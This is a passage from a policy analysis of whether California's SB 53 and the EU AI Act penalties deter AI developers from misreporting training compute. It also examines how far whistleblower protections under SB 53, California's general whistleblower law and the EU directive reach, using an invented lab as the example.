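| 10% | $100,000 | $180 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $18 million |

A company of that size takes in $1 million about every nine minutes. If a false statement let it release a model a few weeks early and earn an extra $50 million, it would still gain $49 million after paying California's maximum fine. A court might count several false documents as separate violations, but the fines would exceed the gain only if it found more than fifty. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were above 2.8%.

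This calculation leaves out other costs. SB 53 doesn't replace other laws, so prosecutors, customers or shareholders might also sue under those. Exposure can also damage the business. Cruise paid about $2.1 million over its incomplete crash report, and California suspended its driverless permits. If exposure would cost an AI developer $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers on top of SB 53's $1 million penalty, the lie that gains it $50 million would stop being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached about 10%.

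Nobody can reliably predict that loss, and a confident company may expect its customers to forgive it.

### What employees risk by speaking up

Employees can make discovery more likely, because it takes several people to hide a large training run. Suppose 20 people know the invented lab's true compute figure and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If each has a 5% chance, the result is about 64%. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues share fears and loyalties, but even a small increase in each person's willingness to report could make a large difference. For level 4 audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal compute that the company hasn't accounted for.

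SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company with the authority to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Judges can block the punishment while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

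Critics think the law protects too few people. An engineer who ran the training or an accountant who paid the cloud bill may know more about a false compute figure than the safety team, but probably wouldn't qualify for protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the legislature's analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law has no proper time limit for bringing a case and doesn't provide compensatory or punitive damages. It predicts long, expensive lawsuits.

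In Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, a press release from before the governor signed SB 53, supporters presented the bill as a way to protect whistleblowers at leading AI labs and carry out the advice of an expert working group. Their best answer to the critics is that SB 53 adds to California's general whistleblower law and leaves that law in force for everyone else. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the general law protects employees in any industry who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, so the accountant would have some protection. SB 53 also preserves the remedies available under other laws, which partly answers the complaint about damages.

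This answer works for employees who report lawbreaking, but not for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that breaks no law, because the general law doesn't cover such reports. Neither law protects contractors, though the Institute for Law and AI points out that AI companies often use them for safety work such as *red-teaming*, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

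SB 53 wouldn't apply to the invented lab, because none of its training runs reaches 10^26 operations. The lab's false figure breaks EU rules, but California's general whistleblower law probably doesn't protect staff who report a breach of those rules to the European Commission.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees, and an employer accused of retaliation has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The directive's protection is broader than California's, but like California's it covers reports of lawbreaking and not of every danger. An engineer at an American lab in San Francisco would probably find the directive hard to enforce against that employer.

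Such an engineer could reduce the risk by not taking any confidential files. It may be enough to tell inspectors which training records to demand and which numbers in them are false. If the lab has already logged hashes of those records, it can't rewrite them undetected after it hears about the tip.
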